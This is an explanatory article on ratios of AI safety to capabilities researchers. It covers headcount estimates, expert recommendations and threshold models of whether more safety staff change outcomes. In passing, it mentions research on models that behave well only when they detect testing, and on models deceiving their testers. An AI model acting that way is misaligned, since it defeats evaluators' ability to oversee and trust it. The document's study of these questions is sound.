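# Hiring ratios between safety and capabilities researchers, and whether they can change the direction of AI development

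## What a hiring ratio is and what it is meant to change

A hiring ratio is a rule or target for how many AI safety researchers an employer hires for each AI capabilities researcher. It can apply to one company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or to the whole field, including universities and charities. Supporters of a higher ratio think knowledge of how to make AI systems safe is growing too slowly compared with the systems' power, and they expect that hiring more safety researchers would narrow the gap.

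Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. In a typical job, an engineer changes one detail of how a language model learns, trains several small models with and without the change, and keeps it if the changed models reach the same score with less computing power. Safety research mainly aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, including by acting against their developers' intentions. A safety researcher might study whether a model behaves well only when it can detect that it is being tested. She would write pairs of tasks, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary use, and compare the model's behavior.

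In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models the economics of how a laboratory divides its computing power and makes a similar distinction. Gan counts training more powerful models and trying out improved techniques as capability research, and work that reduces the danger from those models as safety research. Gan also concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice and that legitimate safety work can advance capability. Both definitions depend on the aim of the research, which an outsider can't easily inspect. Someone who trains a model to follow instructions more closely may be making it safer, easier to sell, or both, and her employer chooses her job title.

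The headcount ratio is the number of safety researchers on the payroll divided by the number of capabilities researchers at a given date. The hiring ratio is the same division applied to the people who joined over some period. By the convention that puts safety first, 1:10 means one safety researcher for ten capabilities researchers. The hiring ratio changes the headcount ratio only gradually. If a laboratory starts with S safety and C capabilities researchers, then hires H more capabilities researchers at a hiring ratio of r, and nobody leaves, its new headcount ratio is

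(S + rH) / (C + H).

A hypothetical laboratory with 50 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers has a headcount ratio of 1:20. Its managers adopt a hiring ratio of 1:4 and each year hire 50 people for safety and 200 for capabilities. After one year the headcount ratio is 1:12. After five years the laboratory has 300 safety and 2,000 capabilities researchers, or roughly 1:7, and the ratio will keep approaching 1:4 without ever reaching it. The headcount ratio has tripled, but the number of capabilities researchers has also doubled, which the policy allows because a hiring ratio sets no upper limit on capabilities work.

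### The idea behind it

The reasoning is older than today's AI companies. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave the name "differential technological development" to the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban, because the world has many independent powers and little surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the natural environment could end humanity. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast different technologies advance and so, perhaps, which of them comes first. In biotechnology, that would mean advancing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He counted work that helps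 attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country did it.

At the time, Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to promote, which may surprise readers who know the idea from debates on AI safety. He argued that superintelligence could help against other dangers, and that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. He applied the strategy to the governance of AI itself in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

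He also limited his case against bans to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. The most powerful AI systems do need large facilities, since developers train them on billion-dollar supercomputers, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The premise that nobody can stop the dangerous technology is therefore weaker for AI than it was for nanotechnology, and anyone who thinks governments could enforce a pause will want another reason to settle for a ratio.

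The reasons for using a hiring ratio are mostly practical. Researchers are easier to count than ideas. Managers already decide whom to hire, so one laboratory can act without waiting for a treaty, and nobody has to agree beforehand on when a system becomes too dangerous to build. Gan describes moving compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems) between capability and safety as a quantitative form of differential technological development. A hiring ratio applies the same idea to researchers.

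But a laboratory can raise its ratio in two ways. The invented laboratory could get from 1:20 to 1:10 by hiring 50 more safety researchers or by dismissing 500 capabilities researchers. Only the second directly slows capabilities work. Gan considers a similar choice for compute. If the extra safety compute is taken from customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date. If it is taken from capability research, the frontier slows and safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level, though the world is also exposed to each level's risks for longer. A target that specifies only the ratio leaves this choice to the laboratory.

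### Staff, money or chips

Proposed hiring ratios differ in what they count. The simplest kind sets the share of a laboratory's researchers who must work on safety, such as one fifth, which is a ratio of 1:4 if all the others work on capabilities. This can force quick changes, because a laboratory below the required share has to reassign people or hire far more safety than capabilities researchers until it complies. A matching rule for new hires disrupts existing teams less, but it changes the overall balance slowly, as the arithmetic above suggests. Under a stricter version of that rule, a laboratory can't make a capabilities offer until it has filled the matching safety post. This would slow capabilities hiring where good safety candidates are scarce.

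A spending target is looser than a hiring ratio. A safety budget pays for machines, data and grants to outside groups as well as salaries, so a company could meet the target without hiring any more safety researchers.

A compute share reserves computing power, which many of those researchers need to run experiments. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a share of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. Compute shares are attractive because compute can be detected and measured. According to Gan, cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving users, though it is harder to see whether the job is for safety or capabilities. Gan's baseline scenario uses assumed rather than measured figures. In it, a laboratory gives 50 percent of its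 compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, so the ratio of safety to capability compute is 1:10.

A laboratory can raise its ratio of safety to capabilities researchers without raising safety's share of compute. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory increased its safety researchers from 50 to 200 but kept safety's share of a fixed stock of chips the same. Its headcount ratio would go from 1:20 to 1:5, and each safety researcher would have a quarter as much compute as before.

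The remaining form works outside the companies and doesn't need their consent. Governments and charities can fund safety posts at universities and nonprofit institutes, which raises the ratio across the field without changing it inside any company. But outside researchers depend on the companies for access to their models, and a company can hire them away.

### What experts have asked for

The closest thing to an expert endorsement of assigning a share of staff to safety is a survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers invited 92 experts from laboratories, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, and 51 replied between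 26 April and 8 May 2023. One statement was that "a significant fraction of employees" should work on safety and alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) rather than on capabilities.

Of the 51 respondents, 37 strongly agreed with the statement, 12 somewhat agreed and two neither agreed nor disagreed, which amounts to 96.1 percent agreement. *New Survey*, a summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that this was one of only seven statements out of 50 with which nobody disagreed. Its mean score was 1.69 on a scale from −2 to 2, the eleventh highest. The 25 respondents who worked at the laboratories gave it a mean of 1.68, close to the 1.73 from everyone else.

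This is weaker support than it looks. Statements in the survey drew 85.2 percent agreement on average, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording helped push the figures up. They also chose respondents for their expertise in AI safety and governance, a group likely to think well of safety work. Most importantly, the statement gives no number, so one respondent may have had a tenth of the staff in mind and another half. Because the wording refers to employees, the total would also include salespeople and lawyers. The survey is also three and a half years old, and the field has changed a great deal since.

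"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors, calls on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. If the rest all went to capabilities, the ratio of that spending to capabilities spending would be at least 1:2. The paper describes the one-third share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which fits best if a good part of the remaining budget counts as neither.

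They first argue that safety is neglected, citing estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern it (a count of papers, not of people). They then argue that scale alone will not solve the neglected problems. A developer can often get more capability by training a bigger model with more compute, but this does not make the system honest or show what is going on inside it. They acknowledge that some aspects of robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in new situations, improve with scale, while others stay the same or get worse. Because few people have worked on many of these questions, more work may well bring progress. They think that starting too early would do little harm compared with being unprepared.

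These are good reasons for spending more than 1 to 3 percent. They don't show why the figure should be a third rather than a fifth or a half, and the paper contains no calculation that does. The paper also defines safety broadly, including bias, the values of different populations and defences against misuse. A company could move some way towards a third with work that has little to do with a system acting against its developers' intentions.

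### The claims a ratio depends on

Whatever the proposal counts, it works only if the hires are additional, they produce safety knowledge, the knowledge arrives in time, and somebody uses it. Because all four conditions must hold, shortfalls in each multiply. If 70% of hires were additional, 70% of those produced something useful, and the same proportion held for timing and for use, about 24 of every 100 hires would make a difference. The 70% figure is arbitrary, but the example shows how four fairly favorable assumptions can yield a modest result.

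A hire is additional only if it leads to safety work that would not have happened otherwise. A laboratory that recruits a professor who was already doing the same research improves its own ratio but not the field's. If it moves an engineer from capabilities to safety and then fills her old post, it adds a safety researcher without reducing its capabilities staff. Renaming an existing team as a safety team changes the number of people counted as safety researchers but not the work they do.

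The additional researchers then have to make discoveries. Bengio and colleagues think some of the open problems may need breakthroughs, and doubling the staff may not double the chance of one. The discoveries also have to advance safety more than capabilities. A result that advances both equally would be what Bostrom called neutral.

A hiring rule takes effect slowly, and the delay reduces its benefit. In Gan's model, safety knowledge scales down every later hazard, so earlier knowledge protects more of what follows. Gan's baseline assumes 18 months between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts. If the hypothetical laboratory adopted its 1:4 rule only at the start of that period, its ratio would rise from 1:20 to about 1:10 by the end, and its newest recruits would have had only weeks to contribute. Hiring years ahead avoids this, provided that the early recruits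 can work on problems that still matter once the dangerous systems exist. Bengio and colleagues want the money spent, but say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

Whether a laboratory acts on its safety research depends on people whom a hiring ratio doesn't cover. A safety researcher may discover that a model deceives its testers, but an executive decides whether to delay the release, and a delay could lose the company money and perhaps its lead over a rival. Participants at a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey listed obstacles to better practice, including that a laboratory might give up profit for safety only if the other laboratories did so too.

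## How many people work on each side

No official register of AI safety researchers exists, so the available figures come from people who searched the web and counted. In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (two people who each work half-time on safety count as one), with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) raised the estimate to about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. The technical researchers study, for example, what happens inside a model or how users can trick it into misbehaving. The others work on policy, governance and advocacy.

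McAleese found the organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and visited their websites. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its headcount. His technical list has 70 organisations with 629 full-time equivalents, 604 of them at the 67 organisations still active in 2025. The largest entry is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50.

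For the big companies, McAleese estimated how many full-time people it took to produce their research agendas and papers. He arrived at 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader was surprised that the numbers were so small, and another thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that his estimates might be too low, because the companies had grown quickly and his method misses employees who work on safety only some of the time.

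Readers also named groups that McAleese had left out. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, pointed to Chinese institutes, "responsible AI" programmes at American universities and academics who study safety without using the label. He added that his own group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had listed. Other counts were too high. McAleese credited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but one of its employees guessed that only a quarter of its work concerned the governance of the most advanced AI.

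McAleese's current count of 600 technical researchers may be too low, but one reader's proposed correction, to between 900 and 1,200, looks too large. The reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. In 2022 he thought the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and by 2025 he thought it had had more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese always discovers people years late, the current count is probably 50 to 100 percent too low. But McAleese had changed a modelling assumption as well as lengthening his list. The new model gives every organisation its present size from the year it opened, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This raises the estimates for early years even if no one is missing from the current count.

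The same assumption makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical staff growing by 21 percent a year, but going from 300 to 600 in three years requires about 26 percent. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is harder to interpret because some of it comes from a fuller list. Some of the rise is real, though, since the number of researchers who name AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar went from 45 to more than 300.

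McAleese's total of 1,100 safety workers seems low. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a small training organisation, now have full-time AI safety roles. If both figures were right, about nine in ten safety workers would be BlueDot graduates, which is hard to believe. Either the field is a good deal bigger or BlueDot defines a safety role more loosely. McAleese agreed with a reader that he had really counted people at AI safety organisations, so the 1,100 is best read that way.

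### Inside the laboratories

Olson (2026) published a broader count of laboratory staff in March 2026 in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The leading laboratories declined to tell her how many of their employees work on safety, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent.

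McAleese counted 85 technical researchers and 20 governance staff at three of those companies, and nobody at xAI. Hiring in the months between the two counts must explain some of the gap, but the definitions also differ. Glass.ai included people who keep AI systems secure, people who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis, and fellows on temporary contracts. It also included participants in bug bounties, which pay people who aren't normally employees for reporting flaws. But a search of public profiles will miss staff who say little about their jobs online, so 373 could be too high or too low.

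OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic, whose objection was the most specific, said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" how many people reduce AI risks as their day job. This could be true but impossible to check. If 5,000 employees each spent 2 percent of their time on safety, they would add 100 full-time equivalents, nearly doubling the 119, and outsiders could not identify that time from LinkedIn profiles.

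Olson takes the small numbers as a sign that the companies care less about safety than they claim. As one example, she notes that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. That may show thin staffing, but it also shows that a single employee can shape every conversation a model has, an influence that headcounts don't measure.

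Later company documents give better figures for total staff, but not for the split between safety and capabilities researchers. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Citing its registration statement, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, which is growth of about 2.7-fold a year. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) puts the team at around 40 in April 2022. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reports that in a later year Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770.

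In September 2026 Anthropic also began to publish regular measurements of its own work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The three measurements do not include the number of people working on safety, so a government or customer who wanted to hold Anthropic to a hiring ratio would still have to ask for the figures or estimate them.

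### Who belongs on the capabilities side

Capabilities researchers are harder to count than safety researchers, who tend to describe themselves as such. Few people have "capabilities researcher" as a job title, and most laboratory employees aren't researchers of any kind. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, analyses the positions open at leading laboratories in early March 2026. Research made up only 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent. Advertisements are an unreliable guide to existing staff, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, since one listing can lead to ten hires or to none. Still, a ratio of safety staff to all other employees would count many salespeople as capabilities researchers.

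Counting only people in research jobs, however, would leave out people in other jobs who also work on capabilities. OpenAI, for example, had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, and Anthropic was hiring engineers to build the simulated environments in which models learn new skills.

The broadest comparison is with everyone who builds AI. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. It trained a classifier to recognise job postings for people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, then estimated the workforce from a set of employee profiles. It excluded people who only use AI tools in other jobs, so its figure is well below earlier ones. The ratio of safety researchers to AI development workers is about 1:865 using McAleese's count of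 600 technical researchers, and about 1:470 using his count of all 1,100 safety workers. Both ratios compare a worldwide safety count with an American workforce, so a worldwide ratio would be even lower.

The 1:865 ratio is a poor guide to the race between safety and dangerous capabilities, because most of the 519,000 people counted on the capabilities side probably adapt existing models for banks, shops or hospitals. The few thousand technical staff at the frontier laboratories have far more influence on when the most powerful systems arrive.

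The table below therefore covers only the four laboratories in Olson's column. It uses McAleese's 85 technical researchers as a narrow count of safety staff and Glass.ai's 373 as a broad one. The figures of 1,100 researchers and 5,500 technical staff are assumptions, equal to 10% and 50% of the 11,000 employees. The 10% roughly matches the share of research jobs among the advertised positions, but the 50% is only a guess.

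| Who counts as capabilities | Narrow safety count (85) | Broad safety count (373) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 frontier researchers (assumed) | 1:13 | 1:3 |
| 5,500 technical staff (assumed) | 1:65 | 1:15 |
| All other employees | 1:128 | 1:28 |

The same four companies can have a ratio of 1:3 or 1:128, depending on who counts as safety or capabilities staff. A laboratory required to reach 1:10 would already comply under some of the table's definitions but would need many times more safety staff under others. The 1:3 ratio is the least fair comparison because its safety count includes security staff and temporary fellows, while its capabilities count includes only researchers.

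### Product safety, security and policy

A laboratory's ratio depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory from the previous section, with 50 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, also employs 70 people who block harmful requests and handle abuse of its products, 50 who protect its computers from intruders, and 30 who write policy. Counting all of them as safety staff raises the total from 50 to 200 and changes the ratio from 1:20 to 1:5.

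There is a reasonable case for counting security and abuse-response staff as safety workers. A security engineer who stops criminals from stealing a powerful model may prevent more harm than a researcher whose paper nobody uses, and it would be odd for a rule about safety in general to leave her out. But the argument for a hiring ratio is about learning in time how to make more powerful systems pursue the right goals, and guarding a network or answering abuse reports seldom helps with that. If supporting staff count on the safety side, the people who run the training clusters and manage the data should count on the capabilities side. A narrow definition of safety can also be abused, because managers can rename capabilities projects to fit it.

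A rule could avoid some of this by requiring separate figures for research, product safety, security and policy. It could also require full-time equivalents based on how people spend their time, which would address Anthropic's complaint about work spread across teams. An auditor would have to check the time records, and employees would have some reason to overstate their time on safety.

Even a perfect count of people would leave out the work done by AI, which is growing. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports, from the company's amended share filing, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Each engineer's average daily volume of code over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. That doesn't mean 45 times as much research, because code can be long and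 useless. Claude also automates safety audits, so safety staff benefit too. If AI multiplied everyone's output equally, the ratio of people would still match the ratio of work. But if a company gave most of its AI agents to capabilities teams, safety's share of the work would fall even if its share of the staff stayed the same.

### How hiring changes the ratio over time

Suppose, for illustration, that under agreed definitions there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, a headcount ratio of 1:10. If employers then hire 1,000 of each every year, a hiring ratio of 1:1, and nobody leaves, the headcount ratio will be 1:2.5 after five years (6,000 to 15,000) and 1:2 after eight (9,000 to 18,000).

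The headcount ratio rises quickly at first because 1,000 recruits double the safety staff in the first year but add only a tenth to the capabilities staff. The ratio rises in any year only if the safety staff grows by a larger percentage than the capabilities staff, which gets harder as the safety staff gets larger.

The next table varies one assumption at a time. Safety hiring stays at 1,000 a year throughout, and people leave at the start of each year, before the new recruits arrive.

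| What happens | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 capabilities hires a year, nobody leaves | 1:2.5 | 1:2 |
| 2,000 capabilities hires a year, nobody leaves | 1:3.3 | 1:2.9 |
| Capabilities staff grow by 30% a year, no safety staff leave | 1:6.2 | 1:9.1 |
| 1,000 capabilities hires, 10% of both groups leave each year | 1:2.1 | 1:1.6 |
| 1,000 capabilities hires, 20% of safety staff and no capabilities staff leave | 1:4.1 | 1:4.2 |
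| The same, but the safety leavers take capabilities jobs | 1:4.7 | 1:5.2 |

If capabilities hiring doubles, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers still improves, but more slowly. If capabilities hiring instead grows by 30 percent a year while safety hiring stays flat, the ratio rises to about 1:5.5 in the third year, then falls, and by the ninth year it is below its starting point of 1:10. A rule that fixes the number of safety hires but doesn't limit capabilities hires could therefore appear to work for three years and then fail.

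If a tenth of each group leaves every year, the ratio improves faster than if nobody leaves, because turnover reduces the old imbalance. Ten percent of 10,000 capabilities researchers is 1,000, so the new recruits only replace the people who left, while the much smaller safety group keeps growing. In practice, a laboratory that wants 15,000 capabilities researchers would hire more to make up for the departures, and the advantage would disappear.

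Departures hold down the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers when mostly safety staff leave. If a fifth of safety staff leave each year and no capabilities staff do, the ratio levels off near 1:4. If those who leave take capabilities jobs, they also add to the other side. An annual loss of a fifth is not far-fetched. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024.

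If safety researchers leave at a higher rate than capabilities researchers, a laboratory must also hire a higher proportion of safety researchers than it wants to maintain. For example, a laboratory might have 1,000 safety and 10,000 capabilities researchers and plan to enlarge both groups by 30 percent in a year. If it expects to lose 20 percent of its safety staff and 10 percent of its capabilities staff, it needs to hire 500 safety researchers and 4,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio of 1:8, to stay at 1:10.

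All these scenarios generously assume 1,000 safety recruits a year. That is more than the entire technical safety field as McAleese counted it in 2025, and his totals imply a net gain of about 100 technical researchers a year. 80,000 Hours thinks the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both staff and funding. One reader of McAleese's post roughly estimated that capabilities work was growing 30 to 40 percent a year. If it grew 35 percent a year and the safety field grew at McAleese's 21 percent, a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 1:10 would fall to about 1:17 in five years, even though the number of safety researchers would more than double.

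## When a higher ratio leads to a better outcome

Whether a fall in the ratio from 1:10 to 1:17 would make a disaster more likely depends on how safety and capabilities research together determine the outcome. Most arguments for a higher ratio use a threshold model, in which the outcome is good only if researchers finish enough safety work before capability reaches a dangerous level. The numbers in these models are invented, but the models are useful for showing what has to be true for a higher ratio to help.

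### What the world needs

An early version dates from 2015, when Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, asked how much capabilities research a safety project could produce and still do more good than harm. FAI stands for friendly AI, an older name for AI with values that humans would favour. Let F be the amount of safety research still needed for friendly AI, and G the amount of capabilities research still needed for AGI. Gooen and Shovelain don't define the units precisely, but they treat a unit of F as comparable with a unit of G.

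The friendliness ratio is F/G. If the world still needs 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capabilities research, the ratio is 10, so from now on the world has to produce ten units of safety research for every unit of capabilities research.

A project's leakage ratio is the amount of capabilities research it produces per unit of safety research. The project helps only if this ratio is lower than G/F, which is 0.1 here. Gooen and Shovelain made up three projects to show how an organisation might use this limit. A simulation of a rat is above the limit at 0.17, although it produces some safety research. A mathematics paper at 0.09 and technical advocacy for friendly AI at 0.07 are both below it.

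The limit depends on how much research remains, because a project lowers the friendliness ratio only if it completes a larger share of the remaining safety research than of the remaining capabilities research. Suppose the world still needs 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capabilities research, and a project produces 11 units of safety research and 1 unit of capabilities research. That leaves 1,989 and 199 units, and the ratio falls from 10 to 9.995. If the project had produced only 6 units of safety research, the ratio would have risen to about 10.02, and later researchers would have had to make up the difference.

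Gooen and Shovelain also considered a group of organisations that sets out to secure the good outcome by itself. If nobody else produces much safety research, then for each unit of capabilities research from the rest of the world the group must produce more than

f / (1 − f × l)

units of safety research, where f is the friendliness ratio and l is the group's leakage ratio. With f at 10 and no leakage, the group has to produce ten times as much safety research as everyone else produces capabilities research. With a leakage ratio of 0.05 it has to produce twenty times as much, because half of its safety research only makes up for its own leakage. At 0.09 the figure is a hundred, and at 0.1 no amount is enough. Gooen and Shovelain call their numbers "a bit depressing".

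The result depends almost entirely on F/G, which they don't estimate. They think safety needs much more research than AGI does. One commenter, jessicat, thought it might need less, because researchers might find a general method for turning safety into an ordinary AI problem, after which advances in AI would help with safety too. Gooen replied that F would be low in that case, which would be good news. If F were half of G, a project could leak almost two units of capabilities research for each unit of safety research and still help. The model is compatible with either view of how hard safety is, but it isn't evidence for either.

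Gooen thought the model's most doubtful assumption was that the outcome depends entirely on which threshold the world reaches first. Gooen wrote that the model "isn't very useful" if people have a long time to work on an AGI while it develops. Gan's model avoids this assumption by letting safety knowledge reduce the danger at each new level of capability.

### What the rest of the world does

Safety researchers who worry about advancing capabilities by accident have also used a simpler model. Add up everyone's contributions to safety and call the total s, then do the same for capabilities and call it c. The outcome is good if

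s > c / k,

where k is a constant. If k is 5, the world needs more than one unit of safety research for every five units of capabilities research.

Nobody knows k, so a higher ratio improves the odds of a good outcome but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose someone believes the ratio the world needs is between 1:100 and 1:1, and that it is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. They would then give a world at 1:10 a 50 percent chance of a good outcome. Raising the ratio to 1:5 would increase that chance to 65 percent, and letting it fall to 1:17 would reduce it to about 38 percent. Someone who believed in a narrower range would expect the same changes to have a larger effect inside that range and no effect outside it.

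A project that adds a units of safety research and b units of capabilities research changes the world's ratio of safety to capabilities research from s/c to (s + a)/(c + b). The new ratio is higher exactly when a/b is greater than s/c. Under this break-even rule, a contribution helps if its own ratio is higher than the world's.

The rule is very permissive. If 3 percent of the world's AI research effort goes into safety, the ratio of safety to capabilities is about 1:32. A project that is half safety and half capabilities passes easily, at 1:1, and even one that is 4 percent safety passes, at 1:24. A safety researcher's work would fail only if more than 97 percent of its effect were on capabilities, which could happen if she accidentally discovered a new way of building AI and other people scaled it up.

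It is natural to object that if the average project does a lot of harm, a project that does slightly less harm isn't good. A fuller version of the model makes it easier to see what the rule is claiming. Developers build AGI when the world has produced C units of capabilities research, and the AGI is safe only if the world has produced A units of safety research by then. Meanwhile, the world produces R units of safety research for each unit of capabilities research. A project that brings AGI one unit closer takes away the time in which other people would have produced R units of safety research. Its net contribution to safety is therefore

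a − R × b.

When R is 1:32, each unit of capabilities research displaces only about 0.03 units of safety research. The rule is easy to satisfy because the world would have done so little safety research in the time lost.

One project can change whether the AGI is safe only if A/C is close to R. If A/C is far above R, the AGI will be unsafe whatever the project does, and if A/C is far below R, it will be safe anyway.

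This also explains why the break-even rule and Gooen and Shovelain's limit can give different answers. In a world where 3 percent of research is safety research, a half-and-half project passes the break-even rule, but its leakage ratio of 1 fails Gooen and Shovelain's example by a factor of ten. If the world needs ten units of safety research per unit of capabilities research and stays at 3 percent, it will fail with or without the project. The project could decide the outcome only if the world later moved close to ten to one, and then it would take about ten units of safety research to offset each unit of capabilities research. The right comparison for a project is therefore the world's ratio in futures where the outcome is close. Today's ratio is a fair guess at that only if little changes.

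### A worked example with 11,000 researchers

Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, each of whom always produces the same amount per year, and that reaching the dangerous level of capability takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. The world then reaches that level in ten years. By then, safety researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of work. The table shows what happens if staff numbers change at the start and then stay fixed.

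| Change | Ratio | Years until the threshold | Safety researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1:10 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Add 500 researchers to each side | 1:7 | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| Add 500 safety researchers | 1:6.7 | 10 | 15,000 |
| Remove 3,333 capabilities researchers | 1:6.7 | 15 | 15,000 |
| Move 435 people from capabilities to safety | 1:6.7 | 10.5 | 15,000 |

Adding 500 people each to the safety and capabilities staffs means the threshold is reached about 5 percent sooner. But the amount of safety work done by then increases by 43 percent, because the safety staff starts out so much smaller.

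The three changes that produce a ratio of 1:6.7, or about 0.15, also produce the same amount of safety work. With constant output, the safety work finished by the threshold equals the capabilities work needed to reach it multiplied by the ratio. That is 100,000 times 0.15, or 15,000, whichever change produces the ratio. If only the amount of safety work mattered, cost would be the only reason to prefer one change to another.

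But the routes take different amounts of time. After 3,333 capabilities researchers leave, the remaining 6,667 need 15 years to do 100,000 researcher-years of work. The 1,000 safety researchers do no more per year than before, but they have five more years. In that time they can use results from one experiment to design the next, and train students who have ideas of their own. Governments also get five more years. People who think today's safety research will miss the threshold anyway have particular reason to want the delay, because something they didn't foresee might turn up in those five years.

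However, removing capabilities researchers is an inefficient way to raise the ratio. At 1:10, adding one safety researcher raises it about as much as removing ten capabilities researchers. Linch made a similar calculation in a comment on *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), using rough totals of 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people working on capabilities. On those numbers, work that slows capabilities is naively a hundred times less efficient than safety research, so someone would need to be about a hundred times better at it to justify choosing it.

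The post copied an essay in which Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers should work on buying time, up from the roughly 20 percent they thought were doing so. They reasoned that any delay gives every safety researcher more time. Someone might buy time by designing a test that reveals dangerous behaviour and leads several laboratories to delay a system, or by convincing laboratories to stop publishing methods that their rivals could copy. People who buy time seldom do it by removing capabilities researchers one by one. In the worked example, an ordinary safety researcher adds ten researcher-years over ten years, while a four-day delay for 1,000 safety researchers adds slightly more.

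Delaying the whole field by four days is harder than it sounds, because one capabilities researcher who leaves for the entire decade delays the threshold by about nine hours. The disagreement is therefore about whether one person can plausibly slow the field as much as ten, or a hundred, capabilities researchers would speed it up. Larsen and colleagues admit that outreach to laboratories can go wrong, and that slowing the more careful laboratories could let a less careful one reach the threshold first.

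Larsen and colleagues also think that a year just before AGI is worth more than a year now, because there will be more safety researchers by then, they will understand the problem better, and they will have something close to the finished system to study. They find it plausible that AI assistants will make a year of alignment research five to ten times as valuable. A pause just before AGI gives safety researchers time to use those assistants, whereas a general slowdown, such as one caused by capabilities researchers changing jobs, also delays the assistants' arrival. A hiring ratio that makes a laboratory hire fewer capabilities researchers today therefore adds time early, when it is less valuable.

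### When research does not add up

Contrary to the assumption so far, safety may not increase steadily as researchers do more work. A laboratory that has solved nine out of ten necessary problems may still have made its systems no safer.

Raising the ratio by adding safety researchers can still help when progress comes in jumps. Suppose safety depends on one discovery, and each researcher-year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it. The chance that someone has made it is 63 percent after 10,000 researcher-years and 78 percent after 15,000, so 50 percent more work raises the chance by less than a quarter. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and if 1,500 people pursue the same mistaken idea, their work is closer to a single attempt.

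Woods and Ace expressed this sort of hope when they wrote that a new researcher might be a year away from the crucial insight. One of their readers disputed that a field's progress closely follows how many people work in it. Both could be right, because more people make a lucky discovery more likely, but a field can still double in size without making progress.

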